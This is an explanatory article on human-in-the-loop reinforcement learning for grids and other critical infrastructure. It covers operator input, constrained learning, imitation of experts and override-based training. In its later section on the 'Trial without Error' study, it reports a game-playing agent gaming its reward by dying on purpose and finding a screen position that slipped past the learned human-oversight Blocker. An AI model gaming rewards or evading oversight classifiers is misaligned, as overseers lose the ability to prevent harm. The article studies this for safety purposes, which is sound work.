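# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for critical infrastructure: how operator input enters learned controllers and what it does to safety

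## Operators, learned controllers and the forms operator input takes

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a control program learns by trial and error while people guide and correct it. Researchers have proposed it for power grids, cooling plants, railways and other systems that control-room staff run today. The operator is the person in the control room responsible for running the system, and the controller is the program that proposes or carries out control actions.

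Many of these systems count as critical infrastructure. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for assets and networks whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on society, and covers power grids, railways and air traffic management. A data centre's cooling plant is smaller, but much depends on the servers it cools.

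### What operators do in a shift

Grid control rooms divide the work among different kinds of operators. At the Nevada utility NV Energy, distribution operators manage the local lines that reach homes and hospitals, transmission operators manage the high-voltage network, and balancing operators keep generation equal to demand, according to *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026) from the electrical workers' union IBEW 1245.

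*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that transmission operators still perform most control actions themselves, talking by phone to field crews and to operators at other control centres. Control centres receive thousands of measurements every few seconds. About every five minutes, software recalculates the state of the grid with one line, transformer or generator missing at a time, covering more than 9,000 cases in the western interconnection. North American rules require this at least every thirty minutes. The operator reviews the cases that break a limit and decides whether to act.

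Operators make many of those decisions without the computer. Suppose three parallel lines feed a city, one is out of service and the other two each carry about 70% of their thermal limit. An experienced operator knows that losing either would push the remaining line to roughly 140%, and it would then trip too and the failure could spread. In Anderson and colleagues' version of this case, the software calculates 134.8%. Operators start with free actions, such as switching capacitors to raise the local voltage or reactors to lower it. Next they take actions that cost money, mainly changing what power stations produce, and they cut off customers last. For the most dangerous limits, they usually have to finish the whole sequence within 15 minutes.

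*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) notes a weakness in this way of working, which is that the tools assess snapshots, so operators must work out for themselves how an action now will affect the grid hours later. Most operators come from line crews or from work on naval reactors and shipboard power, and Anderson and colleagues describe them as sceptical of new technology.

In a plant that depends on cooling, operators may watch for long periods and then suddenly have to intervene by hand. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reproduces this shift in a simulated chemical process, where the operator observes until the first critical alarm. In one scenario, a temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section, and the operator adjusts the flow of cooling water by hand. When that does not solve the problem, a field operator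 goes to the equipment while the control room holds the reactor's temperature. In a data centre or a large building, the available controls are milder, mainly temperature setpoints and airflow.

### Reinforcement learning on a small network

A distribution feeder is the stretch of local network between a substation and its customers. Its voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value, or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Solar panels tend to push the voltage up at midday, and evening demand drags it down. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) pose this problem on the IEEE 13-node feeder, a standard test network, in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*. The controller can switch capacitor banks on or off and use batteries to absorb or deliver both active power (the part that does useful work) and reactive power (the part that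 flows back and forth and mainly affects voltage).

Reinforcement learning treats the task as a loop. At each step $t$ the controller reads the state $s_t$, which here consists of the voltages, the capacitor positions, the batteries' charge and output, and the current load and solar generation. It sends an action $a_t$, a set of capacitor and battery commands. The network moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step. On this feeder the reward is a negative sum of power losses, capacitor switching, heavy battery discharge and any shortfall or excess in the batteries' final charge. The algorithm adjusts a policy $\pi$, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximize the total reward without being given the correct actions.

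Adding them up is the important part. Draining a battery at four in the afternoon may cut losses at once and leave nothing for the evening peak. A value function measures this longer view. In the notation of Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of grid-control tasks for comparing algorithms,

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

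$V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same total if the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every later action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With a good estimate of $Q$, the controller can simply choose the action with the highest value.

Algorithms differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improves the policy using actions the current policy has just chosen, then discards them and collects more. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, whatever rule produced the actions. The difference matters when an operator replaces a capacitor command, for example, because the action that reaches the network did not come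 from the policy. An off-policy algorithm can store that action in the buffer and train on it, while an on-policy algorithm must either correct for it or leave it out.

### Adding a safety limit

The reward above contains no voltage term. One could add a fixed penalty for every violation, but the weight is hard to choose: too small and the policy ignores the limits, too large and it becomes so cautious that it stops improving. The usual alternative keeps safety separate. Give each step a cost $c_t \ge 0$, here the total amount by which voltages lie outside the band, and solve

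$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

In words: earn as much reward as possible while the expected safety cost stays at or below a bound $d$. Most methods turn this into a single quantity, the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi)-d\big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

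and adjust the policy to raise it while they also adjust the multiplier $\lambda$. When the cost exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ goes up and violations become more expensive. When the cost is under $d$, $\lambda$ comes down.

Suppose the limit $d$ is 0.02, policy A earns −10 with a cost of 0.05, and policy B earns −11 with a cost of 0.01. When $\lambda$ is below 25, the Lagrangian favours A, which breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 25 it favours B, which respects the limit, so $\lambda$ falls until the Lagrangian favours A again. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, list this kind of oscillation near the boundary among the method's known faults. They also stress that the method encourages a policy to respect the limits but cannot guarantee that it will.

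A second gap lies between the mathematics and what a grid needs. The bound applies to a cost summed over time and averaged over many runs. Leaving discounting aside, a budget of 0.02 covers either one reading of 1.07 or twenty readings of 1.051, which an engineer would not treat as the same event. Su and colleagues point out that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant, and Marchesini and colleagues concede that the cumulative form is popular largely because it fits existing algorithms. Setting $d$ to zero closes the gap in theory, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically all of them are zero, but $\lambda$ can then never decrease.

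### Why the learning happens in simulators

An untrained policy switches capacitors more or less at random. Anderson and colleagues warn that on a real network, voltages above 1.10 times nominal quickly degrade the insulation in motors and transformers, and a small further surge can cause immediate, permanent damage. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal shows the stakes at national scale. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, summarises the expert panel's final report, which describes gaps in voltage control among several interacting causes, followed by fast voltage rises and a cascade of generators disconnecting. None of the listed factors involves a learned controller. According to the trade journal Power Magazine, equipment that could have absorbed the excess reactive power was available, but operators had no time to make the manual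 decisions needed to reconnect it. This is a decent argument for faster automation, but not for letting a program experiment on the live grid, which Su and colleagues call "an unacceptable risk".

Experiments on a real feeder would also be slow. A run of 100,000 steps is modest for this kind of learning, and at one step an hour it would occupy the feeder for more than eleven years.

The trial and error mostly happens in software, where a grid collapse doesn't cut off anyone's power. RL2Grid uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that was also used in a series of power-network competitions. Each task covers a month of operation in five-minute steps, with lines that fail without notice. However, a policy trained this way learns the simulator's errors too. Real sensors and communication links add delays that idealised models lack, and the layout of real networks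 keeps changing. Anderson and colleagues also observe that engineers model all components of the same rating identically, whereas operators know each one by its sound, its vibration and the resistance of its crank handle. Such knowledge is a good reason to involve operators, but it is also the hardest kind to put into a program.

So far, learned controllers have been trained or run on real equipment mostly where a mistake does little harm. A review by Su and colleagues found examples mainly in building energy systems, with Google's data-centre cooling among the best known, along with a few power-plant projects. In the usual building model, a room's temperature at each step is a weighted average of its previous temperature and the level that the weather and the cooling would eventually bring it to, so a bad command takes a while to do harm and someone can reverse it. Voltage changes too quickly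 to allow this. The same review counts core grid dispatch among the tasks for which safe reinforcement learning is unsuitable, because it may occasionally break a limit.

### Where the operator comes in

*Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) follows a project from the choice of problem through formulation, learning and deployment to maintenance, and finds human decisions in every phase, including writing the reward. This sense of "human-in-the-loop" is too broad to be much use in judging safety, because the person who writes the reward is often a machine-learning engineer who has never worked as an operator. A more useful question is what the operator contributes, and at what point.

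There are three points of entry: before training, during training and in live operation. The input itself takes four main forms.

| Form | What the operator supplies | When it enters | Example on the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Rules, limits or recorded actions | Before training | "Do not switch the same capacitor twice in an hour" |
| Override | An action that replaces the controller's | During training or in live operation | Switching a capacitor off after the controller has called for it on |
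| Judgement | A rating, comparison or comment that becomes a training signal | Mostly during training | Preferring one simulated day's battery schedule to another |
| Warning | A message that trouble is likely, which can also go from controller to operator | Mostly in live operation | "Crews will take this line out at noon" |

The forms of operator input differ in how much information they convey. An override gives a complete action for one particular state. A rating summarizes a whole day in one number, so the algorithm has to infer which command was responsible for it. A warning may not specify an action. The forms also take different amounts of the operator's time, and an operator has no time to compare battery schedules during an emergency.

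These forms of operator input overlap. A rule that enters as a prior may go on blocking commands for as long as the controller runs. An override in live operation protects the feeder at the time, and it becomes a prior if the log later helps to train a new controller. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes this kind of reuse. Its framework collects operators' feedback on the help they receive and learns from their actions, so that each period of operation provides data for the next round of learning.

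Many experiments replace the human operator with a simulated one, a program that intervenes whenever its fixed rules call for it. Akter and Nazaripouya's "human-guidance module", for example, calculates its corrections from a power-flow model, and it never gets tired or distracted by another alarm. Results with such a program are evidence about the algorithm, and only indirectly about people.

### Safer training and a safer controller

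"Operator input improves safety" can mean that fewer bad things happen while the controller is learning, or that the controller does fewer bad things by itself after training. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two, and the field's standard vocabulary doesn't separate them either. For example, a 2015 definition that Su and colleagues quote requires safe reinforcement learning to respect limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which covers both.

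A policy can cause little harm during supervised training and still be unsafe without the operator. Suppose it proposes a harmful command in 5% of steps and the operator catches nine out of ten. Harm then reaches the network in only 0.5% of steps. Without the operator, the figure returns to 5% unless the policy has learned from the corrections. If the algorithm never records what the blocked commands would have done, the policy may have had little chance to learn that they were harmful. Conversely, a policy can break limits thousands of times in a simulator and still behave safely once trained.

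Distinguishing the claims requires measuring the violation rate, the share of voltage readings outside the band, in two ways: for the actions that reached the network during training, including overrides, and for the finished policy with overrides switched off. Akter and Nazaripouya report both and state explicitly that the first does not establish the second. Testing the finished policy with the operator still correcting it would measure the combined performance of policy and operator, which is what matters if the operator is going to stay.

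Whether safer training or a better final policy matters more depends on where the controller learned. Safer training is a real benefit on live equipment, even if the final policy is no better. In a simulator, the violations the operator prevented would have hurt nobody, so the input is useful only if it improves the controller's behaviour after training.

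## Operator knowledge built in before training

Operators' knowledge can enter a controller as a prior before training. A prior is useful if the controller operates the network better after training. Measuring this takes care because many priors stay active after training, so a good score may be due to the prior as much as to the learned policy.

Most of the evidence comes from one task, keeping transmission lines from overloading by rerouting power. A line's loading is its current divided by its thermal limit. In RL2Grid's simulated grids, a line that stays above 100% for more than two five-minute steps disconnects, and its power moves to other lines. The controller can prevent this by rewiring a substation, which costs almost nothing. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect, and moving some of these elements to the other busbar changes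 the paths the power can take.

### Rules for when to act

The simplest prior tells the controller when to leave the grid alone. Write $\rho_{\max}(s_t)$ for the loading of the most heavily loaded line and $\rho_{\text{act}}$ for a threshold that someone sets by hand. Then

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{do nothing} & \text{if } \rho_{\max}(s_t)<\rho_{\text{act}},\\ \text{an action drawn from } \pi(\cdot\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

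This activation rule also removes quiet hours from the experience the policy learns from. Rewards that build up while the controller is idle count towards the policy's last action.

Marchesini and colleagues, whose team includes staff of grid operators in France, Britain and Germany, tested two such rules in RL2Grid with a threshold of 95%. The first is the idle rule described above. The second, the recovery rule, uses quiet periods to return the grid to its original arrangement, one substation per step, starting with the substation that differs most. Operators do much the same because they prefer the original arrangement when nothing is wrong. A policy has great difficulty learning this by itself from a large set of actions. The table gives the average share of a month that each simulated grid kept running with no rule, with the idle rule and with the recovery rule. DQN is an off-policy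 algorithm that acts on an estimate of $Q$.

| Algorithm and rule | 14 substations | 36 substations, random line failures | 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 118 substations, random line failures and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DQN, idle rule | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DQN, recovery rule | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| PPO, no rule | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
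| PPO, idle rule | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| PPO, recovery rule | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SAC, no rule | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SAC, idle rule | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SAC, recovery rule | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On the small grid, adding one simple operating rule raised DQN's score from 0.07 to 0.86. The versions with rules also trained for fewer steps, because checking the rules used part of the fixed 48 hours of computing time. On the larger grids, the rules improved very low scores, but even in the best result the grid collapsed less than a third of the way through the month. The better rule depends on the network, since the recovery rule outperformed the idling rule on all the larger grids but did worse on the small one.

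Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a PPO controller on a 14-substation grid did better when the threshold for acting was higher. The controller survived 45% of the time steps with a threshold of 80%, 68% with 90%, 87% with 95% and 97% with 99%. The share of time with an overloaded line also fell, from 0.149% to 0.009%. Low thresholds seem to cause needless switching, although the authors expect results to worsen again above 100%, where lines would trip before the controller acted. An operator who lowered the threshold after training to give the controller more time to act could make matters much worse, since a policy trained at 99% survived only 18% of the time steps when run at 80%.

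Their test of a recovery rule shows how much a policy can come to depend on its prior. PPO trained and run with the rule active below 90% loading survived 93% of the steps. When they switched the rule off for the final test, the same policy survived 59%, while a policy that had never had the rule survived 87%. The rule improved the combined controller but left the policy worse on its own. This is acceptable if the rule stays on permanently, but testing only the combination would not reveal the dependence.

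An activation rule based only on present loading can also keep the controller from preparing for a planned outage. If a crew will take a line out at noon and loading is well within limits at 11:30, the controller stays idle for the half hour when preparation would be easiest.

### Cutting the list of actions

The number of ways to wire a substation grows very fast. Suppose $n$ elements connect to it, and $m$ of them are generators, loads or batteries. Each element can sit on either busbar, mirror images are equivalent, and no busbar may hold generators or loads without a line. This leaves

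$$2^{\,n-1}-(2^{\,m}-1)$$

arrangements. With seven elements, three of which are not lines, that is 64 − 7 = 57. One more line makes it 121. Van der Sar and colleagues count 178 switching actions on the 14-substation grid, 66,810 on the 36-substation grid and 72,957 on the 118-substation grid. One large substation can account for more than 65,000 of them.

Engineers first shorten the list of possible actions with rules about sound wiring. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues require every busbar in use to hold at least two elements, including at least one line, which leaves 112 configurations on their version of the small grid. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues require at least two lines on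 each busbar in use, so that losing one line cannot cut anything off. Their rule reduces the number of actions from 178 to 73 and the number of possible arrangements of the whole grid from about 390 billion to 330,000.

The two-line rule removes few actions on bigger grids. On the 36-substation grid, it leaves 65,985, nearly 99% of the original list. For grids of this size, most developers use simulation instead. They run a program that tries many actions in stressed situations, count which ones it chooses most often, and keep a few hundred or a couple of thousand. RL2Grid ranks a sample of actions by how long the grid keeps running after each one, and its easiest tasks offer the 50 best. The ranking took 72 hours on a computer cluster.

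Little of this knowledge comes from people in control rooms. One controller in van der Sar and colleagues' survey uses 2,030 actions, of which experts at the French operator RTE selected 30. Another uses nine actions, chosen because they lead to "desirable" arrangements, a term its documentation does not define.

The nine-action list left out actions that a controller needed. Van der Sar and colleagues tested lists of different lengths with a greedy controller, which simulates every action on its list one step ahead and takes the one with the lowest peak loading. It survived every step with 178 or 133 actions, 99.7% of steps with the 73 that pass the two-line rule, and 52% with nine. A greedy controller learns nothing, so the drop came from the missing actions and not from poor training. PPO's survival fell from 87% with 133 actions to 56% with nine. When a simulated opponent knocked out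 lines, the nine actions did slightly better than the longer lists, perhaps because they are more robust, but every controller in that test failed every run.

Selecting actions by simulation keeps those that help immediately and drops those whose benefit appears only after a second or third move. The controller's output doesn't show that an action is missing, because the controller always returns the best remaining action.

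Experts can restrict what a controller trains on as well as which actions it can take. Subramanian and colleagues trained a controller on the one week out of 1,000 with the worst overload. It solved 965 of the 1,000 weeks, compared with 297 for doing nothing, and other choices of training week gave far worse results. They counted a week as solved if any one of 14 to 40 attempts succeeded. That standard is fair for a tool that suggests actions for an operator to check, but much too generous for a controller that acts alone.

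### Copying an expert

Recorded actions are the most direct form of prior. In behaviour cloning, the algorithm receives $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i^*$ that the expert took there, and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make those actions likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i^*\mid s_i).$$

The loss is zero if the policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1. It has no term for reward or safety, so the policy can be only as safe as the recorded actions.

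The most detailed grid study is by de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*. Their experts are two programs. One is a greedy controller of the kind described above. The other, the N-1 expert, simulates each action with each of several lines missing and takes the action whose worst case is mildest. Their network predicts, for every element $i$, the probability $p_i$ that the expert moves it to the other busbar. With $y_i=1$ if the expert did move it and 0 if not, the loss is

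$$L=-\operatorname{mean}_i\; w_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

An action moves only a few elements, so without the weights $w_i$ the network learned to predict that nothing ever moves. De Jong and colleagues therefore gave a weight of 0.1 to elements outside the substations that mattered for the prediction, and 1 to the rest.

After training on 196,477 examples, the network chose the expert's action in about 76% of test cases. It performed better as a controller than expected from that accuracy. The table shows the share of days completed on the 14-substation grid, first with all lines available and then with random four-hour outages twice a day.

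| Controller | All lines available | Random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 expert (greedy during outages) | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Copy alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Copy, with a simulated check of each action | 99.0% | 89.6% | 0.011 s |
| Checked copy, with the N-1 expert (greedy during outages) taking over above 100% loading | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.093 s |

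The copy is thousands of times faster than the N-1 expert, but it occasionally lost a whole day through one bad action. A simulated check caught many of these actions. Surprisingly, the last controller beat both experts when lines failed at random. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the network's preference for common actions helps, because an action that suits many situations is likely to be robust, but they did not test this.

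The same preference is worrying in an emergency. The network chose rare actions even less often than the experts did, and some actions are rare only because the problems they solve are rare. The training data add to the problem, because de Jong and colleagues left out days on which the expert failed and recorded outages only for six lines whose loss the greedy expert handled well. Both choices are sensible, since nobody wants to copy a failure, but they leave little data on the worst situations. Control-room logs would have a similar gap, because serious emergencies seldom happen.

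Experts may also act on information the record omits. De Jong and colleagues found that experts often took different actions in similar grid states, and they suspect the cause was forecasts that the experts consulted but the network didn't receive. The network was right 93% of the time when the most similar recorded state had the same expert action, and 44% of the time when it didn't. The problem would be worse with human operators, because they also act on phone calls from field crews and on what they know about a particular transformer, which a log of switching commands doesn't include.

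Errors can also compound. A policy that departs from the expert in one step out of a hundred has only a 37% chance of staying on the expert's path for 100 steps. Once off that path, it reaches states for which the record has no examples. The usual remedy is to collect new corrections in those states, which is a form of operator input during training.

A gentler use of the record is to start from the copy and then let reinforcement learning improve it. Five of the controllers in van der Sar and colleagues' survey do this. To stop the policy from drifting too far, one can subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the copy of the expert:

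$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Take a state with two possible actions, and suppose that, based on experience, the learned policy would choose the first action half the time. The divergence is 0.02 if the reference policy chose that action 40% of the time, 2.76 if it chose it once in a thousand times, and infinite if it never chose it. The penalty therefore restricts the learned policy most where the expert had almost no experience, including in emergencies missing from the record.

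Imitation also copies operators' habits. Operators today rearrange substations by hand, largely as they have done before, and one reason for trying reinforcement learning is to find useful arrangements they have overlooked. Copying a single action per state narrows the controller's options further, because several actions may relieve the same overload. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) addresses the second problem with "soft labels", which score every action by the line loadings it produces in simulation, so the expert is again a simulator. Van der Sar and colleagues report that this method outperformed the best reinforcement-learning controllers of the time on the 118-substation grid.

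### Writing limits into the problem

The simulator or the controller can enforce some operating rules directly, so a policy does not have to learn them and cannot break them, even if it is badly trained. The grid tasks, for example, allow changes to only one substation per step, or one per region in the newest competition, and about fifteen minutes must pass before the same substation can be changed again.

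Limits on outcomes are harder, since the controller has to foresee what an action will do. Marchesini and colleagues wrote two of them as costs in the constrained form of the problem. The first has a budget of zero and charges the policy whenever demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes an island. The second counts overloaded lines and lines that have tripped:

$$C(t)=\sum_{\ell}\big(O_{\ell,t}+D_{\ell,t}\big),$$

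where $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is over its limit at step $t$, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected it to prevent damage. The total over a run must stay below a fixed threshold.

Both translations lose information an operator would care about. The overload count treats a line at 101% the same as a line at 140%. Unmet demand and islanding end the run at once, so the policy gets no signal about the violation until after the collapse. Even on the 14-substation grid, a Lagrangian version of PPO failed to control the grid effectively, and its overloads were more severe than those of unconstrained PPO. Marchesini and colleagues think the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm to optimise.

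Another option is to build the limits into the calculation that chooses an action. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) does this for generators, batteries and renewable output. Each generator's range and speed of change are strict bounds. Line limits are soft, and a weight sets the penalty for exceeding each one. The weights give relieving a present overload by far the highest priority. They also put a smaller penalty on accepting a predicted overload after a scheduled outage than on cutting wind or solar output to prevent it.

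An operator might well reverse that last preference. Control rooms already have their own order of priorities, which would enter the controller through the weights, but in this case the researchers chose the weights. The full controller completed 706 of 764 simulated weeks. Without this calculation, it completed 682, and the number of runs that ended because no feasible generator schedule remained rose from 7 to 14.

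Operators can also state rules in words for a language model to score, or set safety limits at the plant, but that knowledge enters during training or live operation.

### What search-based controllers still take from experts

Two controllers from 2026 rely much more on simulating the consequences of actions than on a learned policy, so one might expect them to need less expert knowledge.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapt AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. When a line's loading passes 98%, the controller builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is a sequence of switching actions. It runs up to 250 simulations, then picks the branch on which the grid survives longest. A neural network then trains on those choices, so this is also a kind of imitation, with the search as the expert. On the 14-substation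 grid, the best version survived 98.4% of a month on average, against 91.8% for a carefully tuned PPO controller, but it needed about 40 million training steps compared with about 100,000 for PPO.

All the hand-written rules remain, including the 98% threshold, a rule that reconnects lines after an outage, and another that restores the original arrangement when loading falls below 75%. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but they found that search can manage with less pruning. Training was fastest and steadiest with the list of 203 actions, which removes only mirror images. The list of 82, which also applies the two-line rule, did worse, probably because it excludes unusual arrangements needed in extreme congestion.

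Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, from November, collects candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and takes the one with the lowest combined penalty for congestion, lost renewable energy and changes to generator schedules. It has no learned decision rule. On a 118-substation grid it completed 189 of 208 final test weeks, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. RL2Grid's learned policies lasted less than a third of a month on grids of that size. The tests differ in length and allowed actions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

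This controller contains more prior knowledge than any of the learned ones. It has a library of 907 busbar arrangements at 40 substations, all of which had relieved a stressed grid in earlier simulations. It also has hand-set thresholds for comfort, danger and last resort, prepared responses for particular outages, and a pool of simple arrangements near the congested lines that it searches in addition to the library. Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed several of these parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. The full controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks. Without the pool it completed 689, which suggests that the library leaves out some arrangements that matter. It also completed 689 without its check for scheduled outages, which can prepare the grid while loadings are still too low to trigger a plain activation rule.

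They also tried learned replacements for some of these parts. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, the best learned ranking of candidates only matched the hand-designed one, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They note that this is evidence only about the models they tried. Still, the strongest of these grid controllers owes its performance to its hand-built parts.

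One of those parts would be of no use to an operator. In the competition, a simulated attacker cannot start a new outage in a region while any line it can target there is disconnected, so the controller keeps one of those lines open in each region. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues stopped it from opening these lines, the number of attacks over the 764 weeks rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed weeks fell to 679. The same attack rule makes reconnecting lines, a standard operating practice, worse than doing nothing. A controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152. On a real grid, an open line does not prevent lightning from striking another line, and it leaves less spare capacity when that happens.

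## Overrides during training and how the controller learns from them

Overrides during training correct the policy in the states it reaches, which recorded actions often don't cover. They can also prevent its worst actions from affecting the network while it learns.

### Learning to block from a person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested an early version of this with people. They wanted a program to learn a task without a catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. They chose outcomes in three Atari games to stand in for catastrophes. The program was not allowed to move the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner.

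For about four and a half hours, a person watches a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learning program receives a penalty in place of the game's reward. A log records every proposed action as blocked or allowed. The researchers then pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. After that, the Blocker replaces the person and stays on permanently, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

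The Blocker scores each action and stops those above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a safe action, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the program can learn the game.

Two of the researchers did the blocking themselves. They needed no skill at the games, because they had chosen only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Some failures on a feeder can also be avoided at the last moment, for example by blocking a capacitor command that would push a voltage too high. But if the batteries are empty at the evening peak, blocking a command then is too late, because the mistake happened in the afternoon.

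In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs trained with oversight learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. Those trained without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. Saunders and colleagues also trained a version that received a penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause them. It caused far fewer than the version without oversight but never stopped causing them entirely.

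The reason seems to be that the program forgets. Once it avoids a bad action, its new experience contains no examples of that action, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after mastering Pong, the program under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched learning off and made the program always take its most likely action. The program therefore needed the Blocker for as long as it kept learning, and a controller that goes on learning in service may need similar protection.

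### Where the Blocker failed and what it cost

Road Runner was harder because a program can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of a program with no oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked different from its training examples.

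Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting a few careless labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The lower rate still amounts to a thousand deaths in ten million frames. An agent that learns by trial and error is very good at finding the gaps that such mistakes leave.

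The labour cost follows from a short formula. If $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see in training, and $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophe, then the person has to watch for

$$C = t\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The time was short because an untrained program often attempts catastrophic actions. Once the program had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose from 166 to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that good would have taken 110 days of watching.

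This is awkward for critical infrastructure, where nobody wants to start with an untrained policy. A policy that first learned to copy an expert makes fewer gross errors, so the operator has to watch longer to collect enough examples of these errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately searching for catastrophes, which is possible in a simulator, or calling the operator only when the program nears danger or reaches an unfamiliar state. The second approach works only if the rule for calling the operator never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

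The Blocker saves labour compared with having a person watch throughout training. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that four hours of labelling in Space Invaders replaced an estimated 125 hours of supervision. But by their own figures, 40,000 frames were labelled in those four hours, and at that rate supervising all 5 million frames of training would take 500 hours.

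According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), later robotics methods that learn from human takeovers still generally leave the person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. The paper's method trains a second program to do all three and keeps the person as a backup.

### What the algorithm stores after an override

A step with an override involves two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the operator substituted. The next state and the reward result from the substitute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of recording such a step.

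| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | Reward of the substitute |
| Penalty | Proposed | Reward of the substitute, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Substitute | Reward of the substitute |
| Both | One penalty record and one safe-action record | As above |

The naive record pairs the policy's command with the result of the operator's action. If the policy calls for a capacitor that would cause an overvoltage and the operator leaves it off, the record shows the harmful command followed by a healthy voltage, so the policy does not learn to stop giving it. The penalty record fixes this, but it also trains the policy to avoid overrides, which is not quite the same as training it to be safe.

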